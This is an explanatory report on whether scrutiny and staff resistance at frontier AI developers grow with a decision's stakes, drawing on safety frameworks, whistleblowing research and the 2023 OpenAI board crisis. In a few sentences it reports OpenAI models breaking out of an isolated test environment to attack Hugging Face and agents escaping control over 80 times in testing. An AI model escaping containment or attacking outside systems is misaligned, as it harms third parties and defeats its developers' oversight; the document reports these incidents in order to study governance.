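# Whether scrutiny and internal resistance at AI developers grow with the stakes of a decision

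## The question, and who inside an AI developer can object

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Since 2023 these developers have made written promises about how they will test such models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if the tests go badly. They have missed many of the smaller promises. For example, they published some safety reports late and never published others. *Artificial Guarantees*, a collection of broken promises and shifting statements by the campaign group ControlAI, contains further examples.

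People disagree about what those lapses imply for a much bigger decision. Some expect a company that cuts corners on a report to cut them on a dangerous model too. Others expect directors, safety staff and ordinary employees to fight far harder over a decision that could kill people than over a missed deadline, so they see the lapses as weak evidence of how the company would handle such a decision.

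### Safety frameworks, pause triggers and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have certain protections in place before releasing the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls promises of this form "if-then commitments". Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI.

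A pause trigger is a condition, set in advance in a developer's framework, at which the developer says it will halt training or withhold a model. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic was on both lists but has since dropped its pledge to pause. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.

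OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of model capability, the higher of which triggers a pause in development. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open an unprecedented route to such harm, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

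So OpenAI both judges whether a model has reached the level and writes the standard for ending the halt. It may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, it must judge the added risk to be small, say publicly what it is doing and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models became Critical. By August 2026 it was rewriting the document, and a model named Astra was possibly at that level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

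This wording matters for the dispute. A pause trigger could arrive at a single meeting where everyone knows the stakes, but it could just as well arrive as a series of smaller judgements about whether a test result crosses the line, whether the safeguards are adequate, or whether the framework needs amending. Any of these can look about as routine as the deadline for a system card, in which case the people who would have fought the larger decision may never notice that it went against them.

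### Why the small lapses happened

The pessimists argue that a company unwilling to add a few staff or delay a launch by a week to get a report out on time is unlikely to make the much larger sacrifice of halting a training run. The optimists answer that the report was late only because so little was at stake that nobody with any power insisted on it.

Which of them is right depends on why the lapses happened. If the cause was inattention, higher stakes should help, because more people, and more senior ones, get involved. If the cause was competition, higher stakes could make things worse, because the models that can do the most damage also tend to be worth the most money. Brittney Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, takes the second view and blames a system in which companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance. She expects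 that pressure to weaken commitments will grow with the commercial stakes, however careful the individuals are. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, is more hopeful about the people. He thinks that many in the companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies fear losing staff who decide they work for "the bad guys". He is also campaigning for more of this kind of pressure on the companies, so his claim that it has a remarkable track record needs checking against cases.

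### Safety, commercial and personal stakes

That argument uses "stakes" in several senses. Safety stakes are the harm a decision could cause to people outside the company. OpenAI alone uses two thresholds for the worst harms. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers risks including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

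Commercial stakes are the revenue, valuation, investment or market position that a decision puts at risk. Personal stakes are what an employee or director could lose by objecting, such as a job, equity or a reputation. A decision can be large on one scale and small on the other, but at frontier developers the two often rise together. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI, in an essay published on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, said its pause of training and evaluation in September 2026 had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI was arguing for standards that would also bind its rivals, so it had a reason to stress the disadvantage. Still, if the claim is even roughly true, the people who wanted the pause were asking the company to risk a good deal of money.

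The safety stakes of a decision also have to be judged by what people believed when they made it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models in a supposedly isolated environment when the models broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The decision to run that test was grave in hindsight, but whoever scheduled it may have seen it as an ordinary evaluation. If so, the absence of any protest isn't evidence of how staff behave when they know a decision is dangerous. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company "ignored or missed" warning signs (the phrase is from CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The test was a high-stakes decision that met too little resistance only if OpenAI's staff saw the signs and ignored them. If they missed the signs, it was a decision with low perceived stakes that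 turned out badly.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and treat a release that safety staff feared as low-stakes because it hurt nobody. The decision was still high-stakes when it was made.

### Who can object, and with what power

Internal resistance means any attempt by directors, safety staff or other employees to stop, delay or change a decision. It differs from review intensity, which is the time, staff, outside testing and seniority of approval that a decision receives before it is made. A decision that has been reviewed at length may still draw strong objections from staff, or none at all. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). This requirement would raise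 review intensity whether or not anyone inside the developer wanted the run to stop.

Directors hold the strongest formal power. A board can usually dismiss the chief executive, and OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee to oversee safety decisions. The committee can delay a launch over safety concerns, according to Jay Peters in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. But directors cannot delay a launch they have not heard about. *OpenAI board defends CEO Sam Altman against allegations made by former members* (D'Cruze, 2024) reports that Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch only when it was public. When OpenAI later made the committee independent, it announced that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. This is an improvement, but the committee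 still hears about a risk from the people whose plans it might have to delay.

The safety teams that know the most about a model's risks have the least authority over its release. They run the tests and write up the evidence, and at OpenAI a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders then reviews it. The group can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. It has no veto, because OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject its advice. The group is also supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. That instruction is sensible for an ordinary launch but awkward when the group might need to recommend stopping everything.

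Its leaders may not stay long either. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that, as of April 2025, the chair served a one-year term under a rotation that OpenAI defended as balancing continuity with fresh perspectives. By then, two heads of the company's Preparedness team, which worked on catastrophic risks, had left that role in under a year. A chair with a few months left could find it harder to resist a chief executive, or easier, because someone about to rotate out has less to protect.

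Other employees have no formal part in the decision, but they have some rights to information. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. Leadership can therefore overrule its advisers but would struggle to hide this from other employees. Employees can also sign petitions, refuse to work on a project, or resign. The effect of these actions depends on how many people take part and how hard they are to replace. If several hundred engineers refuse, the company may be unable to carry out the decision, whereas a single refusal is only a staffing problem. Employees who resign also lose the chance to argue against later decisions from inside the company.

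A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A report to a regulator, a court or a journalist can lead to action that no employee has the power to take. But whistleblowers cannot stop a release themselves, may owe the company a duty of confidentiality, and risk retaliation, which means being punished for the report by dismissal, demotion or loss of equity. Companies and objectors often disagree about whether retaliation has happened. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, the company said that they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers called that a pretext and warned of a chilling effect on former colleagues (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). If the warning is right, the dismissals raised the personal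 stakes for everyone who stayed.

The same person can take on several of these roles in turn. A researcher might advise against a release, then resign over it, then write to a regulator. Each step brings a wider audience but less access to the next decision.

### Four patterns, and what to ask of each case

How might resistance change as the safety stakes go up? There are four simple possibilities.

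- It rises. Safety staff shrug at a late system card but refuse to endorse a model that could help someone build a pathogen.
- It stays flat. The same few people write the same kind of memo about the late card and about the pathogen, and leadership files both.
- It falls. Employees who grumbled freely about small lapses go quiet when a release will decide the next funding round and the value of their own shares.
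- It appears only above a threshold. Nobody objects to ten small dilutions of a framework, and then half the research staff sign a petition when the company proposes to train straight past a Critical finding.

The general picture does not settle the matter. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, concluded that the largest companies had weakened key commitments even as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). That looks like resistance that stayed flat or fell. But the finding concerns promises on paper, and one month later OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run, which looks more like a rise or a threshold. Even a genuine rise would improve conduct only if it outpaced the growth in commercial pressure. Telling the patterns apart takes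 individual decisions, with the same questions put to each:

1. What was at stake, for safety and commercially, as people saw it at the time?
2. Who objected?
3. What power did they have: to veto, delay, advise, refuse, resign or disclose?
4. Did they object before the decision or after it? (A protest after a release can change the next release at best.)
5. What happened as a result? The company may have changed course for reasons of its own, so a concession that follows a protest is weaker evidence than one that the company attributes to it.
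6. What did objecting cost them?

### Interventions and failures that nobody sees

Public cases are a skewed sample of what happens inside a company. Suppose the safety staff at a developer object to ten releases in a year and get their way on eight, in meetings no outsider hears about. The two defeats lead to resignations and newspaper stories. Anyone counting only the public cases will find two failed objections and wrongly conclude that objecting never works.

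The skew may well vary with the stakes, too. Suppose that staff object to equal numbers of minor and major decisions, and that the press picks up one in ten of the objections to minor decisions and nine in ten of the objections to major ones. Resistance would then appear to be nine times as common at high stakes, with no real difference at all. (These numbers are invented, but some gap of this kind seems very likely, since a quarrel over a dangerous model makes a better story than a quarrel over a deadline.)

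Failures can also go unrecorded, because a team that skips a test without consequence leaves nothing for an outsider to find. California says that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports rather than 80 confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents". OpenAI describes its inquiry as extensive and transparent. If the state is right, though, even an investigator with subpoenas could not get a full account, and lists compiled from news reports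 must be far less complete.

Some of this may improve, because in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other outside organisations deep access to its models and internal systems, with public reports to follow, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The organisations will assess how the models behave and how good the safeguards are. They may well find failures that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but they have less reason to record who argued against what inside the company.

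A shortage of cases is harder to fix. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra, in September 2026, was the first model the company placed at its Critical level. Nearly every other decision on record was made with lower stakes in view, which makes two of the four patterns very hard to separate. If resistance appears only above a threshold, resistance below that threshold will look the same as resistance that stays flat. A long run of weak objections to middling decisions fits both patterns, but they lead to opposite forecasts for a pause trigger.

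## Whether serious wrongdoing is reported more often in other fields

AI developers have so few catastrophic decisions on record that other workplaces are the best place to look for a link between stakes and resistance. Since 1980, researchers have asked accountants, nurses, soldiers, police officers and tens of thousands of US civil servants what they did, or would do, about wrongdoing at work. Researchers commonly count both a complaint to a supervisor and a letter to a newspaper as whistleblowing, so their figures cover much of what safety staff do when they object to a release.

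### What people say they would do

In nearly all the research on this question, people say they would report serious wrongdoing more readily than minor wrongdoing. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviews 217 studies of what makes people intend to blow the whistle. Fourteen of the studies examined the severity of the offence, and in all fourteen people were more willing to report worse offences. In one of them, perceived seriousness mattered more than whether employees could report anonymously.

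A tally of fourteen out of fourteen gives only the direction of the effect, which could still be small. Nicholls and colleagues also left out work that had not been peer reviewed, and studies that find nothing are harder to publish. Only 30 of the 217 studies dealt with past events. In 117, researchers described invented wrongdoing and asked participants what they would do, and in the other 70 they asked for general views on whistleblowing.

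In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples (18,781 people) to compare the intention to report wrongdoing with actual reporting. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to intention than to actual reporting. The scenario studies, which measure intention, therefore probably overestimate how much severity changes what people do.

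Small correlations are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into rates. Imagine 200 employees, of whom 100 have seen something serious and 100 something minor, and suppose that half of the 200 report it. A correlation of 0.2 between seriousness and reporting would mean that 60 of the people who saw something serious reported it, against 40 of those who saw something minor. (This is only an illustration. Real cases seldom split so evenly, and the rates shift when they don't.)

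According to Bjørkelo and Bye, in *On the Appropriatness of Research Design*, the meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found a much smaller average correlation, 0.05, between intending to report and actually reporting. Taken at face value, this means that whether employees say they would report barely helps predict whether they will. If 100 employees say they would report, 100 say they would not, and half of the 200 again do, a correlation of 0.05 gives 52 or 53 reports from the first group and 47 or 48 from the second.

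### Why intention and action diverge

That figure of 0.05 comes from only two studies, and Bjørkelo and Bye think it is probably too low. One study took place in fast-food restaurants, where employees said whether they would report a colleague for giving away French fries and whether they had reported one in the past year. The correlation between the two answers was 0.18. But some employees may have reported a colleague, suffered for it and decided never to do it again, so they would count as having reported without intending to. Bjørkelo and Bye found no study that recorded people's intentions first and then waited to see who reported.

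Even so, there are good reasons to expect people to report wrongdoing less often than they say they would. Answering a questionnaire carries none of the risks of reporting. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, note that people overstate their willingness to report, and cite an experiment in which only 9.4% of participants blew the whistle when they had the chance.

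Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, tried to measure the gap between intention and action within a single study by surveying 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. He found that the same factors influenced hypothetical and real decisions, but to different degrees. In hypothetical cases, employees underestimated how much the fear of retaliation would affect them and how much compliance measures, such as training and a code of conduct, would help them. Oelrich explains this with a theory from psychology that people act differently from how they intended when they misjudge how much control they will have.

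This seems to contradict Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, who found that the threat of retaliation lowered people's intentions to report but had no relationship with actual reporting. Bjørkelo and Bye suggest that the results differ because field researchers have measured fear after people decided whether to report. In one such study, from 1984, employees who had taken a complaint outside their organisation expected more retaliation than employees who had stayed silent. Those who complained may have been unusually brave, or they may have learned to expect retaliation after complaining. Either way, the missing correlation does not rule out that fear deters people from reporting.

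Judgements of seriousness have the same weakness. Employees have good reason to remember wrongdoing as grave if they risked their careers to report it, and as trivial if they kept quiet. Later surveys could therefore find a link between seriousness and reporting even if seriousness played no part in the decision.

### What civil servants did when they saw wrongdoing

The largest body of evidence on actual reporting comes from the Merit Systems Protection Board, a US agency that protects the integrity of the civil service. Its researchers ask federal employees whether they personally saw wrongdoing, or had direct evidence of it, in the past year. Those who did then pick the most serious case and say whether they reported it and to whom.

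The share who reported rose from 26% in 1980 to 40% in 1983 and 48% in 1992, according to *An Integrated and Empirically Tested Social Psychological Model of Whistleblowing* (Anvari, 2018). For 2010, Dungan and colleagues had answers from 42,020 employees, of whom 3,770 had seen illegal or wasteful activity. Of those, 1,764 told someone with the power to act, 1,312 told nobody, and 601 told only friends, family, co-workers or someone unspecified. The reporting rate was 47%, or 57% if the 601 are excluded, as Dungan and colleagues did.

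So no more than about half of the observers reported in any of these years, even though each was describing the worst thing they had seen. That might have been only a wasteful contract. The surveys are also a poor test of whether severity affects reporting, because an employee who saw a small problem and a large one describes only the large one, so the small problems that people let pass are mostly missing from the data.

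Other research does support a link between severity and reporting. *The Role of Personality in Whistleblowing* (Fischer et al., 2024) cites two studies, from 1985 and 2013, in which reporting rates rose with the severity of the wrongdoing. The 2013 study covered public employees in Australia. Nicholls and colleagues add that among these employees, perceived seriousness and the harm an employee had personally suffered each predicted reporting better than attitudes to whistleblowing did.

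However, the share of US federal employees who reported wrongdoing they had seen was about the same in 2010 as in 1992, even though this was the one period when the wrongdoing seems to have become more expensive. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints, noted a significant increase by 2010 in the number of employees who had seen wrongdoing that would cost over $100,000. The comparison is crude, because inflation alone pushes more cases over a fixed sum and the two reporting rates come from different analyses. Still, if severity had a strong effect on reporting, the rate might have risen over this period.

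### Safety problems, and the belief that nothing can be done

Whether people report wrongdoing depends on its kind as well as its size. In *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?*, Near, Rehg, Van Scotter and colleagues (2004) surveyed employees of a large military base. Those who had seen mismanagement, sexual harassment or unspecified breaches of the law were significantly more likely to report it than those who had seen theft, waste, discrimination or safety problems.

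Safety problems were among those reported less often, which is striking because they are the ones that can kill people. Near and colleagues did not hold severity constant in that comparison, so the safety problems may have been small ones, such as a missing guard rail. But if employees reported in order of physical danger, safety would have ranked higher.

Observers who stayed silent most often said they did so because nothing could be done. Similarly, in a later study cited by Bjørkelo and Bye, observers were more likely to report wrongdoing if they felt they had leverage in the situation (an odds ratio of 2.34, where 1 would mean no relationship). The odds ratio for having a proactive personality was 1.43. The US government's summary of a later survey report, GPO's *Blowing the Whistle*, also states that employees are more likely to tell management about wrongdoing if they believe that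 management wants to know and will act.

High stakes could therefore discourage reporting as well as encourage it. High-stakes decisions usually come from the top of an organisation and have money behind them, and those are the decisions that a junior employee is least likely to think anyone can reverse.

### Whether serious wrongdoing brings harsher retaliation

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran count dismissal, demotion, worse working conditions and public attacks on the whistleblower's character as retaliation. Retaliation is common but far from universal. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), 55% of those who reported wrongdoing in 1980, and 53% in 1983, said that nothing had happened to them. By 2010, about a third of people who believed they had been identified as the source of a report perceived threats or acts of reprisal, according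 to the Office of Special Counsel. Federal Times' *Blowing the whistle–still not easy* (2011) reports that the proportion of whistleblowers who experienced at least a threat had risen since 1992.

The trend seems to have continued. Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination* cites a later survey in which perceived reprisal for whistleblowing rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016. All of these numbers come from employees' own accounts. An employee might see a demotion as reprisal when the manager describes it as a reorganisation, much as OpenAI and three safety researchers it dismissed disagree about why they were dismissed.

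It is much less clear whether more serious wrongdoing in itself leads to worse retaliation. On the military base, Near and colleagues found that the type of wrongdoing was related to how comprehensive the retaliation was. Somers and Casal, in *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing* (2011), found no such relationship among management accountants who had dealt with financial fraud, although the type of wrongdoing did affect whether they reported it. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded that features of the workplace might predict retaliation best.

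The wrongdoer's rank is a better guide to whether people report wrongdoing. Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis (2022), in *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing*, cite several studies in which people who reported high-ranking wrongdoers were more likely to suffer for it. They add that organisations are less likely to act against powerful employees, possibly because they depend on the wrongdoer or on the wrongdoing. In their own meta-analysis of 22 experiments, participants were more willing to report someone close to their own rank (by about a third of a standard deviation) and less willing to report a friend (by almost half of one). Colleagues of the same rank are also the most likely to become friends, so the two effects often work against each other.

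At an AI developer, the chief executive and the board make the serious decisions. Staff who oppose those decisions are accusing the most powerful people in the company, so their personal risk probably rises with the safety stakes, whether or not severity has a separate effect.

Fear of reprisal could offset most of the effect of severity on reporting if it is more common among people who see serious wrongdoing. In fifteen of the studies that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed, people were less willing to report when they risked personal harm, such as losing money or a job. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 40% of unafraid employees would report minor wrongdoing and 60% would report serious wrongdoing, and that frightened employees are a third less likely to report either kind. If fear affects 10% of those who see minor wrongdoing and 90% of those who see serious wrongdoing, the overall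 reporting rates are about 39% and 42%. The overall gap is then only about 3 points, even though it is still 20 points among employees who aren't afraid.

Fear of retaliation and the seriousness of wrongdoing can also both push people to leave their jobs. In *Predictors of responses to organizational wrongdoing*, Casal and Bogui asked 330 management accountants how they would respond to wrongdoing at work. The more serious the wrongdoing and the more retaliation they expected, the more they intended to leave. They intended to stay and report when they expected a report to work. These are only intentions, which may not match what people do, but they suggest that some of the extra concern at high stakes leads to resignations.

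### Moral intensity, and how AI risk scores on it

The usual explanation in this literature for why severity would affect people's responses comes from Thomas Jones, who argued in 1991 that moral issues differ in "moral intensity" and that people respond more strongly to the more intense ones. *Consequence Seriousness, Gender, and Intentions to Blow the Whistle*, by Wise, Barnett and Brown, explains that, in his view, more serious consequences make an issue more intense. The size of the consequences is only one of six components that Nicholls and colleagues list. The others are social consensus, probability, delay, closeness to the victims and the number of people affected.

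The direct evidence for the theory is weaker than it appears. Nicholls and colleagues found a positive relationship between moral intensity and whistleblowing in six of seven studies, and a partial one in the seventh. However, they defined the category for this count as "the strength of a person's morals", whereas Jones's idea concerns the issue the employee faces. The count may therefore mix the two, and the list of components is more useful for asking what sort of issue AI risk is.

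On size it scores about as high as anything can, given the death tolls in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Suppose a researcher believes that a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten thousand people. The expected toll is ten deaths, which most people would consider a very good reason to object. But 999 times out of 1,000 nothing happens, and the researcher who fought the release seems to have panicked.

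The time between a decision and the harm it causes varies. If a model helps someone build a weapon, the harm may come months or years after the model's launch. An agent that breaks out of a test does its damage within days, as Hugging Face found in July 2026.

Social consensus is low, and this may matter most inside a company. Almost everyone agrees that taking bribes is wrong, but people who have read the same test results can disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe to release. An objector will see capable colleagues who aren't worried. The victims are also usually strangers, while the objector works closely with the people whose launch is at risk.

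So AI risk combines an enormous possible harm with low or uncertain scores on most of the theory's other components. The theory doesn't specify how to weight the components, so it can't predict how strongly people will react. It does suggest that their reaction might change when a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, because the harm becomes more probable and closer in time, and colleagues find it harder to disagree about it. Since several components rise at once, resistance would look to outsiders as if it appeared only above a threshold. A slow accumulation of ambiguous results would not have this effect.

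### Lawful decisions about future harm

Most of the research concerns wrongdoing that has already happened and that broke a rule. The federal surveys cover illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. An employee who is worried about the next model release may have no illegal act to point to, because nothing has gone wrong yet. This makes it harder to gather evidence, and it may also leave the employee with less legal protection, depending on the law's threshold for protection.

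A small, definite breach may then be easier to report than a large, uncertain danger. Anyone can check that a system card came out later than promised, but a safety team worried about a model that passed every required test has no clear violation to report. If employees respond more to clear violations than to expected harm, some minor lapses will draw more formal complaints than decisions with far higher safety stakes.

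A pause trigger could help here. Once a developer has promised to stop training at a certain test result, continuing past it is a breach, which more closely resembles the wrongdoing that people in other fields report. Employees would only have to show that the company had broken its promise, which is far easier than proving that a catastrophe was likely, unless leadership can redefine the threshold or dispute the result.

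The lack of intent to cause harm also makes AI concerns less likely to be reported. Nicholls and colleagues cite a study in which people were more likely to report intentional wrongdoing than accidental wrongdoing, and hardly anyone thinks AI developers are trying to cause a disaster. It is harder to report a colleague for honestly misjudging a risk than for stealing, because the misjudgement is easier to forgive.

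Loyalty may also discourage reporting more strongly. In the federal data, Dungan and colleagues found that employees who cared about fair treatment of people outside the organisation were more likely to report wrongdoing, while those who cared about loyalty to the organisation were less likely. These motives are hard to separate at a company with a safety mission. An employee who believes the company is more careful than its rivals may keep quiet for the public's sake, thinking a scandal would only help those rivals.

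Some differences instead make reporting more likely. Safety staff are employed to find and report danger, and in all five studies that Nicholls and colleagues found on the subject, people were more willing to report when doing so was part of their role. A warning about future harm can also achieve more than a report of past harm, because it might prevent the harm entirely rather than only lead to punishment.

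Employees may be more likely to take such a warning outside the company if they believe someone there has the power to act on it. Anvari distinguishes dissent, which he defines as speaking up to the wrongdoers, from whistleblowing to an outsider. In his studies, people were more likely to dissent when they felt they had power within their own group, and more likely to blow the whistle when they felt they could draw on the power of an outside body. By that account, a safety researcher who has lost an internal argument won't go to a regulator, even about a great danger, without believing that the regulator could do something about it before the release.

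If neither route looks promising, an employee can still resign. A researcher with offers from other laboratories loses less by resigning than most accountants would, which gives the researcher some protection against retaliation.

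## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, using the strongest power that anyone inside an AI developer has. He returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The directors' sworn testimony, most of it public only since 2025, is mainly about a loss of trust in Altman, and safety is a secondary concern. Many people believed that the board had seen something dangerous and acted to stop it. If so, this would be the clearest case of resistance growing with the safety stakes, and also of resistance failing.

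### From the dismissal to the reinstatement

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. Its directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. A majority of the directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive without any investor's consent.

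Three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair. In their announcement, they said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered their work. They gave no examples. Brockman resigned that day, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

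OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would go against its mission. Sutskever described the meeting in an October 2025 deposition, part of which is public as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but he did not think this was such a case.

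That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner has publicly disputed his account. The talks were brief, and Sutskever said Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday, after negotiations over Altman's return broke down, the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days.

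On Monday, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. OpenAI's staff then sent the board a letter demanding that all the directors resign and that Altman and Brockman return. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

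The board gave way late on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive, although not yet as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

### What the directors knew and had not said

Most of the evidence about why the directors acted comes from a lawsuit over a different dispute. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accuses Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). They therefore had a strong incentive to draw out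 the most damaging parts. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman rejected the criticism and told the jury he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote. He testified that it had not been feasible because he needed a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession. He said their reasons differed and that he could no longer remember them. In his deposition, he described only thinking about the removal during that year, and he collected the screenshots after the independent directors asked for them. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports instead that he spent the year gathering evidence.

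The result was a 52-page memo. On its first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley in a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about his removal, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

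Murati supplied most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots. She testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The public did not know in 2023 that Murati, who stepped in for Altman, had also provided much of the case against him.

However, Sutskever had not investigated everything he put in the memo. For example, he wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He suggested people for the directors to interview but did not know whether the directors had spoken to any of them. He later said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge and now saw second-hand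 knowledge as a reason to investigate further.

### Whether a safety emergency caused the dismissal

Days after the dismissal, news reports claimed that researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery called Q*. These reports were consistent with the board reacting to a dangerous model, but Toner gave a different explanation at the trial. Ortutay and O'Brien quote her as saying the directors talked about "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause".

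Nearly all the reasons she gave concern Altman's candour and his relations with the board. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a fuller list of her reasons, including his honesty, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes and complaints about him from two of his senior managers. She also complained that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT's launch, which she learned of through an employee's question to another director, but she did not claim that ChatGPT was too dangerous to release.

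Two of the complaints concern safety reviews. McCauley testified that Altman once told the board that three variants of ChatGPT had been through OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release, when only one had (Courthouse News). Sutskever's memo has a section accusing Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the safety board. That complaint arose from GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of a model already on sale. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Sutskever said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to.

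Both complaints concern whether Altman told the truth about a review, and neither describes an emergency. The products involved were incremental. The complaints still became part of the grounds for dismissing a chief executive, although optimists expect insiders to tolerate lapses as small as a skipped or misreported review until something bigger comes along. They mattered in combination with other evidence. Sutskever said he included the screenshots to build a picture from "a large number of small pieces of evidence".

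Two other statements support this. Within days of the vote, Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A special committee of the new board, led by Taylor and Summers, then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the company had an obvious interest in these conclusions. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent, but that he was too removed from the process to judge the investigation.

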